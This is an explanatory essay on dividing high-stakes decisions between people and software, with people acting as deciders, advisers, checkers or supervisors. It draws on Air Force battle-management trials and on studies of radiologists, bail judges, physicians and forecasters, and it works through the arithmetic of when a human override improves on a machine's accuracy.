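# Human-machine teaming in high-stakes decisions: people as advisers, supervisors and checkers

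## Machines that decide better and the roles left to people

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and automated systems. Usually the machine helps and the person decides, which makes sense when the person is the better judge. It is less clear what the person should do when the machine is right more often or works too fast for anyone to keep up. This question is most pressing in high-stakes decisions, where a mistake can kill people, and military planning is one area where people now face it in practice.

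A battle manager matches aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to tasks while an operation is under way. Software might offer a battle manager several complete plans for an airstrike in under a minute. The US Air Force set planning problems of this kind in a trial called DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in late 2025. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, while people typically took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

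In the familiar arrangement, this software is a decision-support system. It gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation, and the person makes the decision. The battle manager reads the plans and picks one. The battle manager could also do at least three other jobs.

An adviser supplies information or an estimate, and the machine (or a fixed rule) then makes the decision. For example, the battle manager might hear over the radio that a tanker aircraft is leaking fuel, which the software has no record of. The battle manager enters the leak, the software ranks the plans again, and the top plan is sent out.

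A checker examines the machine's recommendation before it takes effect and can object to it. For example, the software picks a plan and the battle manager reads it for mistakes. A battle manager who replaces the plan with a different one is overriding the software.

A supervisor sets the system's goals and limits, watches its results over many decisions and can stop it. As supervisor, the battle manager might forbid any route within range of a certain missile battery, set a minimum fuel reserve, and then let the software send out plans all night without reading each one.

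These arrangements differ in what happens if the battle manager says nothing. With ordinary decision support, nothing happens, because no one has picked a plan. If the battle manager is an adviser, the machine goes ahead without the news about the tanker. If the battle manager is a supervisor, the plans keep coming. If the battle manager is a checker, the outcome varies, because some systems wait for approval and others go ahead unless someone objects in time.

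The published DASH 3 figures compare plans written by people with plans written by software. They don't include a score for a person choosing among the software's plans, even though the Air Force intends to keep that job for people.

### Three senses of "outperform"

A machine can outperform people by being more accurate, by being faster, or by handling more cases than the available people could. A machine that leads in one of these ways may not lead in the others. In DASH 3, the best software was both more accurate and faster than people. In the previous round, DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, but according to the U.S. Air Force, the software was only as accurate as people.

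A machine that is no more accurate than people can still produce too many solutions for people to check one at a time. Someone with one hour to read 6,000 solutions has 0.6 seconds for each. The Air Force also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, 1,800 of the 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

A lead in accuracy depends heavily on the test. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, cautioned that the DASH 3 organisers had deliberately put people under time pressure with problems outside their normal training. He added that the company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data beforehand so that its software could process it. The gap between 97 and 48 percent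 is therefore a poor guide to how software and people would compare on a familiar problem with messy data.

Whether a machine decides better also depends on the kind of question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that military decision-support software is prone to fail in settings that differ from its training data. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack good models and direct observations. Software that calculates fuel and range very well may be poor at predicting an enemy commander's next move, and data on actual combat are scarce.

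### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were having the argument about accuracy long before planning software existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book that compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally, perhaps after talking with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl had only about 20 comparisons, with outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend, but the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them.

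Many psychologists of the time thought the comparison was a mistake. Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist, held that it is a fallacy to infer one person's chances from a group's rate. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because that person either will or won't.

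That may be true, but it is little help to someone who must decide without knowing which it will be. A parole board that predicts reoffending for everyone in Allport's group will be right about 80 times in 100. A clinician can beat that only by predicting that some people won't reoffend and being right about more than half of them. This is difficult because only about 20 in 100 people in the group will not reoffend.

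Later evidence mostly supported Meehl. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly better in 64 of them, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10 percent. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 percent.

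People sometimes draw broader conclusions from these numbers than they support. Ties between people and formulas were very common. A tie is still a reason to use the formula, which costs little and isn't affected by fatigue, but it isn't evidence that people judge badly. The studies also dealt with human health and behaviour, where there are plenty of past cases for building a formula, so they don't settle whether people or formulas would better predict the course of a war.

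Meehl also gave the standard example of when to ignore the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation. It doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare, but this one is known for certain and means the professor will almost certainly stay home.

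The leaking tanker is a broken leg in this sense, and so is much of what a person can still offer a more accurate machine. But most extra facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included clinical interviews, where one would expect a perceptive person to notice something extra. This may be because interviews supply many vivid details that feel decisive but aren't.

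The example also leaves open how to use the fact. A checker would use it to override the machine, while an adviser would enter it as one more input and let the machine calculate how much it matters. Both approaches lead to the same decision for the professor's leg, but they differ when the fact is weaker evidence, such as a limp.

### Levels of automation

Engineers also asked how much of a task to hand over to a computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced a ten-level scale that engineers still use. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time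 to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale changes what happens when the checker doesn't respond. At level 5 the machine waits for approval, so a distracted checker causes a delay, whereas at level 6 it acts unless stopped, so a distracted checker can let a mistake through.

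The undersea work also gives a clear example of supervision. In a system under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, an operator could teach a mechanical arm a routine, such as taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box. The operator could then press one button to start the routine, and the computer would move the arm. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button. The operator's work had changed from steering the arm to programming it, watching it and intervening.

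A single scale doesn't show that a system can automate one part of a job and leave another alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The planning software in the Air Force trial is highly automated in analysis and fairly high in choosing, since it writes and compares whole plans, but it carries out nothing. An autopilot is nearly the opposite. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who automates a stage has to ask what new job that creates.

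Critics of the scale also complain that it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Carrier aviation is a counterexample. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, reports that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still watches the launch closely and remains responsible for the aircraft.

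### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate about weapons uses coarser terms, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out the common version. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and fires without any human input. In a follow-up paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched "on the loop" to the Pentagon's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and added that supervision can be so limited that a person nominally on the loop is effectively out of it.

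Ohlund uses the same terms differently in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The colonel says that a person in the loop helps to build the decision. When a person is on the loop, the computer does all the recommending, sorting and prioritising, and the person then makes some final decisions. If that person walks away, no final decision gets made, whereas a weapon with a person on the loop in the weapons sense can still fire after the person leaves. Two officials could therefore agree to keep "a human on the loop" and mean opposite things.

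Official policy has not cleared this up. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that wording does not specify at what point a person must act. Yet a defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to judgment, care and clear human responsibility. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still noted a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. More fundamentally, Kahn objects that putting a person in front of a machine does not make it safe, and that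 believing it does gives a false sense of security.

### How people go wrong with machines, and how to count it

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the typical errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a battle manager approves a plan that sends an aircraft out without enough fuel to return. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

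Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little, given its failures. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, either by following its wrong advice or by missing problems it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies.

The words "than its accuracy warrants" matter in these definitions because a single error, even a terrible one, does not show bias. Someone who accepts every plan from software that is right 97 percent of the time will make three commission errors in every hundred decisions. That person may still be doing as well as anyone could, if nothing available at the time would have distinguished the three bad plans from the good ones.

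To measure how well a checker performs, we therefore have to count the good plans as well as the bad ones. Suppose the software produces 1,000 plans, 30 of them wrong, and a checker reads them all.

| | Plan is wrong (30) | Plan is right (970) |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker objects** | Hit: 24 | False alarm: 97 |
| **Checker accepts** | Miss: 6 | Correct acceptance: 873 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong plans that the checker objects to, here 24 out of 30, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct plans that the checker objects to, here 97 out of 970, or 10 percent. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker who objected to every plan would have a perfect hit rate. Even with two rates that look good, this checker is right in only 24 of 121 objections. About four in five objections are to correct plans, because the software produces so few wrong ones.

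## When adding a person improves on the machine alone

A checker who raises four false alarms for every real catch can still be useful if a false alarm only prompts a second look. If each objection replaces the machine's answer, the same checker can do a lot of damage. A simple formula gives the net effect:

> team accuracy = machine accuracy + share of cases where an override corrects an error − share of cases where an override creates one

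A person can change the score only by correcting a wrong answer from the machine or by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The score stays the same if the person leaves the machine's answer alone or swaps one wrong answer for another.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine answers a yes/no question, such as whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and is right 90 percent of the time. A person judging the same cases alone is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person does equally well on the cases the machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Multiplying the rates gives four outcomes:

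| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 72% | 18% |
| **Machine wrong** | 8% | 2% |

In every 100 cases, the person and the machine disagree on 26, and the machine is right in 18 of those (69 percent). A person who always insists on their own answer corrects 8 of the machine's errors but overrides 18 of its correct answers, which lowers the team's accuracy from 90 percent to 80 percent. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss gives 85 percent.

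To improve on the machine's 90 percent accuracy, the person has to be selective about when to overrule it. In every 100 cases, the person disagrees with the machine correctly in 8 and wrongly in 18, so their rate of overruling must be more than 2.25 times as high in the first group as in the second. Someone who overrules the machine in three quarters of the first group and one quarter of the second gains 6 percentage points and loses 4.5, for a team accuracy of 91.5 percent. If they overrule it in only half of the first group and still a quarter of the second, the team's accuracy is 89.5 percent, which is worse than the machine's alone.

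The figure of 2.25 applies only to disagreements. The hit rate and false-alarm rate cover all of the machine's wrong and right answers, respectively, and the ratio between them must be higher. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time gives nine right answers for each wrong one, so the hit rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. If the machine is right 97 percent of the time, the hit rate must be more than 32 times the false-alarm rate.

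The same checker can therefore raise one machine's accuracy and lower another's. On yes/no questions, a checker who objects to 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones would raise a machine's accuracy from 85 percent to 88.5 percent, but would lower a 90 percent machine to 89 percent and a 97 percent machine to just under 90 percent.

In freestyle chess, players may consult any computer they like. In 2005, two amateurs running three computers won a freestyle tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little and is usually wrong to overrule them.

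### Knowing when one is right

A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can still help if they know which of their answers to trust. Suppose a person with 80 percent accuracy feels sure in half the cases, and is right in 95 percent of those and 65 percent of the rest. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time in both halves, the person should override it only when sure, which gives the team 92.5 percent accuracy.

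Psychologists use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculated how much it matters and tested their predictions on image classification. They paired 20 versions of image-recognition software with people who had labelled the same pictures and rated their own confidence. For each picture, a rule chose the answer of whichever partner was more likely to be right at its stated confidence. Some less accurate partners made for a better team because their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. People may choose between the answers much less well than the rule did.

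### When both make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that people and machines make independent errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that their judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. For example, if a battle manager and a planning program both use an outdated map, both will miss the new missile battery.

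If the machine is still right in 90 percent of cases and the person in 80 percent, but both are wrong in 6 percent instead of 2, the person has less to add. The person is right and the machine wrong in only 4 percent of all cases, while the machine is right and the person wrong in 14 percent. The most the person could add falls from 8 points to 4, and the required ratio rises from 2.25 to 3.5. If the person were wrong every time the machine was, they could add nothing, however good their judgement about when to speak up.

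### What experiments show on average

The best outcome is complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either one alone. Many studies test only whether people do better with the machine than without it. A team can pass that test and still do worse than the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes. It measures differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or AI alone, whichever was better. That loss is small but statistically significant.

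On average, teams did better than either people or the machine alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, a machine spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the machine's advice 69 percent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the machine was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together reached 90 percent. By the formula, adding a person lowered accuracy by 4 points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 points on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

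The type of task also mattered. Teams showed an average loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and an average gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

There are good reasons not to generalize from the average of −0.23. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and their results varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect in either direction. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the average provides little evidence about people as advisers or supervisors. Most experiments scored overall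 accuracy, which can hide the value of a person who catches rare but disastrous errors.

Newer experiments show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. By October 2026 they had 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

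People in these experiments may also have had little chance to learn when to override the machine. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. With such feedback, teams averaged 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 below. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the machine explained its advice, with teams averaging 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

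### Radiologists

Radiology is a good test because the people are experts and have information that the software lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Some X-rays came with the software's probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The software used only the image. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

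The software was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its estimates and theirs was even more accurate, so the radiologists had useful information that the software lacked. Yet showing them the software's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the clinical history improved it by about 4 percent.

When the radiologists could see the software's estimates, their own moved about 18 percent closer to them, so they were taking the advice into account. The advice helped when the software gave a condition a probability near zero, but it made the radiologists worse when the software's estimate was in the uncertain middle range.

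Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software's evidence too little weight compared with their own. That alone would have reduced the benefit without doing harm, because they would still have adjusted their assessments in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm arose because they also treated the software as an independent second opinion, even though both were reading the same image. If a faint shadow worries the radiologist and also raises the software's estimate, the radiologist counts the shadow twice.

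Although the average did not change, results varied widely, and about 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the software. The software was an academic program from 2019, and a newer one might give different results. For this program, the researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the software alone or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who sees the software's answer.

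### Judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A simple algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

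A judge might override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. To separate that preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85 percent of defendants with the algorithm releasing the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. They measured misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

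No one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released almost everyone below a given risk score. They measured how misconduct changed as judges released more of these defendants, then extended the trend to the point where judges would release all of them. The results depend on that extrapolation, though they held up when the researchers did it in several different ways.

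The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

The other tenth of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts that were not in the algorithm's data. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

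Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm much more reliably than they could identify those judges. Even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise, which makes it hard to let only the best judges override the algorithm.

### Physicians

The best-known trial with a language model is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with only their usual reference sources and half with GPT-4 as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports median scores of 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

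The physicians had access to a system that was much better at diagnosis than they were, but they gained almost nothing from it. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. It also used written descriptions of patients, whereas a physician at a bedside has to notice what belongs in the description.

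Later studies are more mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, clinicians gained about 5 points from using a model. But the likely effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average gives almost no guidance on what to expect there. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform the model by itself.

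People and machines may work better together on writing tasks. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared ways of writing explanations for simulated end-of-life cases in intensive care. Raters preferred chatbot drafts revised by physicians to explanations written by either alone, for both medical validity and empathy. This fits the earlier pattern for open-ended tasks, but the evidence comes from one hospital and reflects only raters' judgments of the explanations. The study did not test whether they would help real families.

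### The Air Force trials

The task in the Air Force's DASH 2 trial was to choose which available weapon system would best destroy a given target. In DASH 3, the task was to produce whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time, software** | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| **Time, people** | No figure given | About 19 minutes |
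| **Number of options from software** | 30 times as many as human-only teams | More than people |
| **Valid options, software** | About the same as people | 97% for the best tool |
| **Valid options, people** | No figure given | 48% |

These results make a strong case for giving planners the software, but they can't show whether planners improve on the software alone. According to the U.S. Air Force, the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the software. That is an easier test than comparing people using the software with the software alone. The DASH 3 figures don't include people and software working together. To find out whether a battle manager adds anything, the Air Force would need to score people alone, software alone and both together on the same problems.

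The trials also left out much of what a battle manager might know that the software might not. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, according to Breaking Defense. A plan counted as "valid" if it passed the Air Force's evaluation, without being flown against an enemy.

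The override formula can at least help identify what to measure. The imagined checker described earlier reads 1,000 plans, 970 of them good, and objects to 24 bad plans and 97 good ones. If the checker replaces each rejected plan with one of their own, and 48 percent of the replacements are valid, as in DASH 3, the checker fixes about 12 bad plans and spoils about 50 good ones. That leaves roughly 931 good plans out of 1,000.

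Now suppose the checker asks the software for its next plan instead, and that plan is also valid 97 percent of the time. The same objections fix about 23 plans and spoil about 3, leaving roughly 990 valid plans. The false alarms do little harm because the plan that replaces a valid one is usually valid too.

That second total assumes that the next plan doesn't share the first one's flaw. If the software has no record that a tanker is leaking, its next plan may rely on the same tanker, and the battle manager can keep rejecting plans without getting a better one until someone enters the leak.

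## People as advisers whose information goes into the machine's decision

Software usually advises people, but a battle manager who enters a report of a fuel leak into the software is advising it. This arrangement suits a machine that weighs evidence better than people do but doesn't receive information sent by radio.

Using people's information in a machine's decision takes five steps. First, designers work out what information the machine lacks and ask people for it, because a battle manager who doesn't know that the software has no maintenance data may not think to mention a leak. Second, someone records the answer in a form the machine can use. Typing "Tanker 3 looks bad" in a chat window doesn't affect the plans, but lowering the number in the fuel field changes every plan that relies on that tanker. In a targeting case discussed later, an analyst's note never reached the targeting database.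 Third, the machine weights the input by how accurate similar inputs have been, and fourth, it makes the decision. Finally, someone finds out how much fuel the tanker had and tells the battle manager, which helps improve the next estimate and the weight it gets.

The software hardly needs to weight a confirmed fact. If a tanker has turned back, the software should drop it from every plan. But much of the advice people give is estimates, such as how much fuel a leaking tanker will have left in an hour, which can be wrong.

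### How much weight the advice should get

Suppose the machine and the person each estimate the same quantity, and neither is too high or too low on average. The rule takes a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the person's estimate and 1 − w on the machine's. This weight gives the smallest errors:

> w = (σm² − ρσmσh) / (σm² + σh² − 2ρσmσh)

Here σm is the standard deviation of the machine's errors, which is roughly their typical size, and σh is the standard deviation of the human's errors. The correlation between the two sets of errors, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

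The formula comes from minimising the error variance, or average squared error, of the combined estimate:

> (1 − w)²σm² + w²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσmσh

Raising w slightly from zero reduces this quantity only if ρσh is less than σm, so the person should get a positive weight only if ρ is below σm/σh. A person whose errors are typically twice as large as the machine's can still help if the correlation is below one half.

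The table shows this for σm = 1 and σh = 2, and compares the best weight with a plain average of the two estimates.

| Correlation ρ | Best weight on the person | Error variance with best weight | Error variance with plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20% lower than machine alone | 25% higher |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 9% lower | 45% higher |
| 0.5 | 0 | No change | 75% higher |

The same adviser can make the result better or much worse, depending on how much weight the machine gives their information. The gains are also modest. At a correlation of 0.2, an adviser worth including reduces the error variance by about 9 percent.

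Above 0.5 the formula gives the person a negative weight, which moves the answer away from what the person said. This can make sense because such a person tends to err in the same direction as the machine but further, so the gap between them suggests which way the machine is wrong. Relying on this is risky without a lot of data on both, and a cautious designer would not let the weight go below zero.

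Setting the weight doesn't require separate values for σm, σh and ρ. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives an equivalent formula that depends on how well past disagreements predicted the main forecast's errors. If the truth has tended to lie about 14 percent of the way from the machine's estimate to the person's, the person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.14.

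One study tested this idea with the roles swapped, using four language models as advisers to existing forecasts from prediction markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 yes/no questions. The best of the models had about 25 percent more squared error than the existing forecasts. Yet adding the models' forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35 percent, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.9 percent. The result shows that a clearly worse forecaster can improve a better one, though these advisers were machines and people might not do as well.

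Two details of that study also apply to human advisers. The models' advice lost about half its value when they saw the existing forecast before making their own, which is a reason to get a person's estimate before showing them the machine's. The study also dealt with short records, where luck can make the weights badly wrong. Tiwari and colleagues blended the weights for each category of question with the weights for all questions. A category's own weights made up half the blend if it had 50 past questions, but only a sixth if it had 10. A rule could blend a new battle manager's weights with those for all battle managers in the same way.

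### Asking only for what the machine lacks

Suppose the software calculates that the tanker can hand over 40 tonnes of fuel, and the battle manager thinks the leak will reduce that by 5. If the software prompts for a complete estimate, the battle manager has to redo the whole calculation, perhaps in their head, and might answer 31. The software can't separate the 9-tonne difference into 5 from the leak and 4 from rough arithmetic. If it instead prompts for an adjustment to its own figure to cover anything the calculation left out, the battle manager answers "5 tonnes less".

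Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call this second answer a private information adjustment. They proved, in simplified mathematical models, that when people make random errors, asking for this adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. The advantage grows with the errors people make in using data the algorithm already has, and shrinks with the errors they make about their private information, which also enter the adjustment. If a forecaster were perfectly consistent, both methods would be equally accurate, since the algorithm could learn exactly how that person uses the shared data and subtract its effect. Experiments with students and online workers supported the models' predictions.

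People can adjust the machine's figure without seeing it, but they need to know which facts the software has already counted. If the software hasn't counted the leak, the battle manager can say to subtract 5 tonnes without seeing the figure of 40.

Information that the algorithm lacks matters a good deal even when people make the final prediction themselves. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showed people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. People tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to use the same weight whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. For example, someone who always gives the two predictions equal weight will adjust only half as much as they should when they know about a large order that the algorithm has missed. When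 they know nothing extra, they will still move a good prediction halfway towards a guess.

This habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing people which factors the algorithm used, but not how it used them, cut the error by 25 percent. In a third, error fell by 34 percent when the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

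A fixed rule can make the same mistake as these participants. If it gives every full estimate a weight of 0.14, the battle manager has too little influence on the day of the leak and too much on every other day. Asking advisers for adjustments instead of full estimates largely solves this, because an adviser with no extra information can answer zero.

A rule can still avoid some errors that people make when they combine the information themselves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and combines the two imperfectly, including by neglecting the correlation between them. The radiologists who counted the same faint shadow twice made this mistake. People also tend to overrate their own evidence, so advisers shouldn't set the weight their information gets. *Designing Human-AI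 Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that this overrating explained people's weak response to AI predictions better than distrust of the AI did.

### Which adjustments helped companies

Companies have used something close to this arrangement for decades. Software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, and planners adjust the forecasts to allow for things like promotions. Planners usually set the final forecast, so strictly speaking they override the software rather than advise it, but the long record of their adjustments can be used to measure the value of human input.

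Fildes and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an article for practitioners on the same research, planners adjusted 75 percent of the forecasts and were too confident that this would help.

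One possible explanation for the pattern is that planners make large changes when they know something specific and small ones when they are tinkering, but later evidence gives this less support. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, though large downward changes again did well. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to cues that contained little or no useful information.

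One remedy is to correct the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual biases, which improved the forecasts in the 2025 study. For example, if a planner's upward changes have typically been twice as large as they should have been, a rule can halve the next one. Using the finding about size to justify a rule that ignores small changes would be a mistake, because planners could get around it by asking for bigger ones. Requiring planners to state a reason seems better, since a reviewer can later check whether the promotion or the leak was real.

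Planners' optimism about sales also may not carry over to other work. An officer estimating enemy strength may be too pessimistic, and only that officer's record would show it.

### Forecasting world events

Intelligence agencies care about questions with much less data, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition on such questions for nearly three years, until May 2020. One entrant, a system called SAGE, collected forecasts from 1,085 people on 398 problems and combined them with forecasts from statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* describes how SAGE gave more weight to forecasters assessed as more skilled and corrected for overconfidence.

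IARPA reports that the programme beat the best human-only systems by 10 percent in accuracy. At the time, the natural question was whether machines could improve on a crowd of people. With today's models, the question is whether people can improve on the machines, and a comparison with people alone doesn't answer it.

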